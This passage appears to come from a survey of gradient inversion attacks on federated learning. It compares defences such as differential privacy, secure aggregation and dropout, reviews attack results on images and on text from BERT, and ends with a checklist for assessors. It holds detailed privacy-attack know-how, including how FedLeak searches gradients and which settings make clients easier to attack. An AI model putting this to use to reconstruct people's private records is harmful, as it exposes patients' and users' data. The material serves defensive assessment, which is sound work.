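Eloul and colleagues propose filling each batch with images of one class, or replacing cross-entropy with a squared-error loss. On MNIST with a single fully connected layer, both changes made successful attacks rare at batch sizes of 4 and 6, and accuracy barely fell in most configurations. In convolutional networks, the protection disappeared as the layers became wider, and they expect large ResNets to be more vulnerable.

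These tests used standard attacks based on Euclidean or cosine distance. Some attacks on large batches, including SPEAR and the Cocktail Party Attack, don't use labels, so it's unclear how much a batch with only one label would hinder them. Such a batch also reveals the label of every image in it.

### Ranking the defences

The table ranks the defences by the strength of their guarantees. The last five have no useful guarantee, so their order reflects the test results and is much less certain.

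| Defence | Guarantee | Attacker covered | Measured cost | Largest batch tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, small ε, noise added by clients | Limits every attack on an example, or on a client if the noise is set for that | Passive or malicious server | CIFAR-10 accuracy of 61.88% at ε = 1 and 89.09% at ε = 10, against 93.91% | Whole dataset in each step; the bound holds at any size |
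| Secure aggregation | Server learns only the sum | Passive server; a malicious one only if it doesn't tamper with the model | Up to 1.98 times the communication | 640 images, where a malicious server succeeded |
| NODE | None established | Existing attacks | 0.9 to 1.9 points of accuracy, 22% more time | 16 |
| Noise with ε in the thousands or more | Almost none | Some passive attacks | Not measured in the attack studies | 32 |
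| Pruning | None | Mainly older attacks | 1.6 points of accuracy at 90% | 16 |
| Gradient mixing | None | Standard attacks on small networks | Little on MNIST | 8 |
| Dropout | None | Attacks that don't estimate the switched-off neurons | From a gain of 6 points to a loss of 19 on a small transformer | 16 |

Differential privacy and secure aggregation also work well together, because secure aggregation hides individual updates in a sum and differential privacy adds noise that limits what the sum can reveal. There is little evidence on how well the other defences work for large batches. None of the studies of NODE, pruning, mixing or dropout tested them against SPEAR++ or the recover-and-subtract attack.

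## How closely do the experiments match deployed federated learning?

Even without a defence, a real client may be harder to attack than the clients in most published experiments. The experimental clients typically put all their data into one batch, take a single training step and send the raw gradient. Du and colleagues point out that a real client usually trains on many small batches, sometimes for several passes through its data, and may compress the update before sending it.

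Du and colleagues also rank the assumptions that attacks rely on. A passive server has the model, the update and the number of examples, and it can assume that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Assuming that it also knows the distribution of the client's data, its local training settings or its batch normalisation statistics is much stronger. They consider tampering with the model unrealistic because clients could easily notice it.

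Other researchers dispute parts of this ranking. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the server ordinarily knows the learning rate and batch size, as it would wherever it sets them. *GUIDE* (2025) notes that suitable public datasets exist for several tasks, so a server could often find data like the client's. Guo, Wang and colleagues disagree in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, because the server may not know what the client's data looks like. Researchers also disagree about access to individual updates. Zhu, Yang and colleagues argue that a server has to see them to reject poisoned ones, which secure aggregation would make difficult.

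Fan and colleagues reviewed federated learning studies and software libraries, particularly in healthcare, to find out which settings are common.

| Setting | Earlier attack studies | Common practice, according to Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Often 1 to 8, at most 48 | 16 to 64 |
| Local training | Usually one step | One step, or one pass through the local data |
| Starting weights | Often a wide uniform distribution or pretrained | The software's default random weights in about 70% of cases |
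| Time of attack | Usually the first round | Any round, since a client may join late |
| Normalisation statistics | Available to some attackers | Clients don't have to share them |

These settings come from papers and software rather than an audit of running systems, but they suggest that a single local step is more realistic than Du and colleagues imply.

### What several local steps do to an attack

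Suppose a model has one weight w, its loss for an example x is (w − x)²/2, and the client's only example is x = 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves w from 0 to 2 and the second moves it to 3. If the server treats this as a single step, it divides 3 by 0.5 and gets x = 6. If it accounts for both steps, it can use w = 0.75x to recover x = 4. But if the client used a different example in each step, w ends at 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂, and many pairs of examples give the same final w.

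Du and colleagues tested gradient matching on clients that took several steps on the same small batch. The table gives LPIPS scores, and they count any score above 0.1 as a failure.

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 images | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 images | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |

Here the attacker treated the whole update as one gradient. In a second test, the client split its data into mini-batches, and knowing the client's settings hardly helped the attacker. After ten mini-batches on CIFAR-10, LPIPS was 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it.

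Guo and colleagues found a larger benefit on CIFAR-100. After five local epochs with batches of 16, an attacker who simulated the client's training exactly reached 14.85 dB, compared with 11.03 dB for one who treated the update as a single gradient. They conclude that practical FedAvg by itself resists gradient matching. The scores are low, but with exact simulation they don't fall as local training gets longer (14.50 dB after one epoch, 15.17 dB after two). The one-epoch results for an attacker with the wrong settings are identical at batch sizes of 1 and 16 on all three similarity measures, which looks like a copying error.

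The effect of extra steps also depends on the attack. When Zhu, Yang and colleagues added a second local step on a single face, the reconstruction quality of their two-stage attack fell from 21.57 to 14.99 dB, while that of HFGradInv stayed at about 15 dB. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so the weights barely moved between steps. The two-stage attack probably got worse because it matches the sizes of the gradient entries, which a second step roughly doubles. An attacker could correct for this much more easily than for a client that trains on hundreds of different images.

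### The argument that the practical risk is limited

Guo and colleagues tested three families of attack, using 64 images from each dataset and mostly a ResNet-18. Gradient matching required no external resources, but it was sensitive to almost everything about the training. Changing the network could matter more than using a large batch. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from a ResNet-18.

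Attacks that use a pretrained image generator produced better-looking pictures, but these can be misleading. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the client's gradient with random noise, and an attacker who knew the label still got convincing pictures of the right kind of object. The pictures came from the generator and the label, so they revealed almost nothing about the client's photograph beyond its label.

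The third family requires a malicious server. *Robbing the Fed* recovered 60 of 64 CIFAR-10 images at B = 64, but its attack needs an extra layer that clients can see. Guo and colleagues therefore consider gradient matching the most practical of the three, although its performance is unsatisfactory, and they consider the other two impractical. They advise clients to avoid sigmoid activations, use larger batches and several local steps, and check the model they receive.

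Du and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their tests with single gradients, attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but worked poorly beyond those limits. Even successful reconstructions could miss the private part of an image. For example, one attack recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

They also attacked nine image classifiers during 100 rounds of training. The risk was mostly in the early rounds, and for VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about round 15. In another test, rounding gradient entries to two bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%.

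The general claims in these studies are broader than their evidence supports. Du and colleagues write that gradient inversion works exclusively in early training, but the two-stage attack later recovered single images from well-trained networks. Both studies also largely leave out analytic attacks by a passive server. Guo and colleagues define analytic attacks as requiring a malicious server, and Du and colleagues say that a passive one can recover only a single image from a shallow model. SPEAR and the recover-and-subtract attack have since recovered whole batches exactly. Those attacks need a suitable fully connected layer and a single gradient, so they don't overturn the findings about convolutional classifiers trained with FedAvg.

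A second systematisation, *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), by Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, covers 107 publications and is less dismissive. It distinguishes eight kinds of attacker and finds that gradient matching is most dangerous with FedSGD, a ResNet and small batches. Nobody has systematically studied how similar the public data must be for attacks that rely on similar data. Carletti and colleagues also warn that newer changes to the model are harder to detect than older ones, although their client-side checks caught all four attacks they tried. In their view, ordinary image-similarity scores often underestimate the privacy risk of approximate reconstructions.

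### FedLeak: a stronger attack under more realistic settings

Fan and colleagues designed their attack, FedLeak, to test the claim that realistic settings protect clients. The attack is passive, adjusts the pixels directly and requires neither the client's normalisation statistics nor data similar to the client's.

The researchers argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched poorly. An older attack on single images stopped at a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2. Adding visible noise to the true image changed its gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack's noisy results weren't close to matching the gradient. The researchers also cite a proof that different inputs give different gradients in certain fully connected networks. The proof covers only single inputs, so it doesn't rule out two different batches having the same average gradient.

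FedLeak changes the search in two ways. It compares only the larger gradient entries, which respond more strongly to changes in the image. It also checks a point slightly ahead before each adjustment and takes a smaller step if the direction of improvement is about to reverse.

The main tests used 100 simulated clients and a ten-layer ResNet with pretrained weights. The attack ran at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The table gives PSNR in decibels for one local step. The last three datasets have images of 224 by 224 pixels.

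| Dataset | B = 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.06 | 21.33 | 19.83 |
| ImageNet | 20.07 | 19.07 | 19.01 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 23.35 | 22.47 | 22.16 |
| LC25000 (lung and colon tissue) | 18.40 | 17.73 | 16.06 |

GradInversion reached only 11.26 dB on CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 16. FedLeak's score on LC25000 fell from 18.40 to 13.55 dB when the client made one full pass through its 200 tissue images, which took about 12 steps. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of these reconstructions closely matched the content of the originals, compared with 0.35% for ROGS, a rival attack that uses an image generator.

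The volunteers' figure of one in five is more informative than the SSIM of 0.68, which Fan and colleagues call impressive. ROGS had an SSIM of 0.55 while recovering almost nothing, so a fairly high score on these tissue images is weak evidence of recovery. One in five is still a serious leak if the images are medical, but it is far below the near-complete recovery that some single-step experiments report.

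FedLeak became ineffective when secure aggregation combined the updates of three clients, covering a total of 576 images. In this test, the protocol added 702 seconds of computation per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training. Fan and colleagues say that most of the studies they reviewed avoid such protocols because of the overhead.

### The same attack under another protocol

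Zhu, Yang and colleagues reran FedLeak in a widely used testing framework, on a ResNet-18 with Kaiming-normal weights. With just one image, it scored 11.92 dB on ImageNet and 12.83 dB on LC25000. Both scores are well below what Fan and colleagues reported for batches of 16.

FedLeak did much better in the original setup, but the network, weights and test procedure were all different there, so the comparison doesn't identify a single cause. Random weights alone don't explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues found networks with random weights easier to attack than pretrained ones, though they used the software's default weights rather than Kaiming-normal ones. The activation function may matter more, since the original setup used sigmoids. Guo and colleagues found that most values entering the activations lie between −2 and 2, where a sigmoid is almost a straight line and so does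 little to obscure the input.

If the published FedLeak scores also depend on sigmoids, they are weak evidence about the ReLU networks that most clients would train, even if the batch sizes and datasets are realistic. A low score for FedLeak in the other framework doesn't show that those networks are safe either, because the two-stage attack recovered the same kind of single image at over 20 dB.

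### A correction to the results on text

In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang and Li examined the code of earlier gradient-matching studies. They found that every study that used a network with dropout or batch normalisation mistakenly computed the client's gradient in inference mode, which switches dropout off. A real client trains with dropout on, which makes its gradient harder to match.

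They corrected the mistake in LAMP, an attack that alternates between matching gradients and reordering the recovered words, and ran it on the language model BERT. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words two texts share, regardless of order.

| Text | Dropout off | 10% dropout | 30% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 90.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | 73.7 | 33.3 | 30.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 65.4 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
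| SQuAD (questions with context) | 79.1 | 65.4 | 39.7 |

The table doesn't fully support Wang and Li's conclusion that such attacks pose minimal threats to large language models in conventional federated learning. With dropout at 10%, a common rate, the attack still recovered many of the words, though seldom in the right order. Individual words, such as a diagnosis or a name, can be sensitive. The scores also appear to come from a single example per dataset.

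In another test, Wang and Li gave LAMP the change in the model's weights instead of the gradient, and its score on one short film review fell from 100 to 20. But the client seems to have trained only once on that review. With plain gradient descent, the change in weights would then be a fixed multiple of the gradient and contain the same information. The lower score may therefore come from the optimiser or the attack's settings.

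The correction doesn't apply directly to DAGER and SOMP, which start by testing which tokens fit the gradient. Dropout could disrupt that test too, because it alters the embeddings before they reach the attention layer. A client that fine-tunes without dropout doesn't get this protection against either kind of attack.

### A regulator's concern is not a breach

The Swedish privacy regulator assessed what could happen in the heart-failure pilot and did not conclude that anyone had reconstructed a patient's record. The experiments in this section used public datasets and simulated clients, so they don't provide evidence of a real reconstruction either.

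The reassuring results for images also don't show that the Swedish project was safe. Valadi and colleagues note that it used tabular models, and they leave open whether their findings about image models apply to other data. Diana and colleagues argue that tabular data is less safe than it seems.

In a project with two hospitals, rather than the usual thousands of phones, each hospital would probably take part in every round with much the same records, which would give an attacker repeated observations of them. Secure aggregation would also help less, because the server would need to collude with only one hospital to see the other's update.

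### What an assessor needs to know

A published recovery rate applies only to systems that resemble the one in the experiment. To judge the resemblance, an assessor needs to find out:

- whether the server sees each client's update or only a sum, and how many independent clients contribute to it
- how many different records each update covers and how many local steps produced it, since a client with 200 records and a batch size of 16 doesn't send the gradient of 16 records
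- who chooses the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and whether clients return normalisation statistics
- which layer comes first, which activations the network uses, and whether dropout and batch normalisation are in training mode
- how far training has progressed, and how often the same client returns with the same data
- the size of the images or length of the texts, how often labels repeat, and whether the attacker was given the labels
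- what the study counted as a recovery, and whether a real attacker could tell the correct results from the false ones.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered 94.7% of the images in ImageNet batches of 128. That rate applies to a single FedSGD gradient from an untrained network whose first layer is fully connected. A hospital that trains a convolutional classifier for a full local epoch meets none of these conditions, so an assessor can't use that rate to estimate the hospital's risk. The hospital would need to test its own model and training procedure with attacks suited to both.
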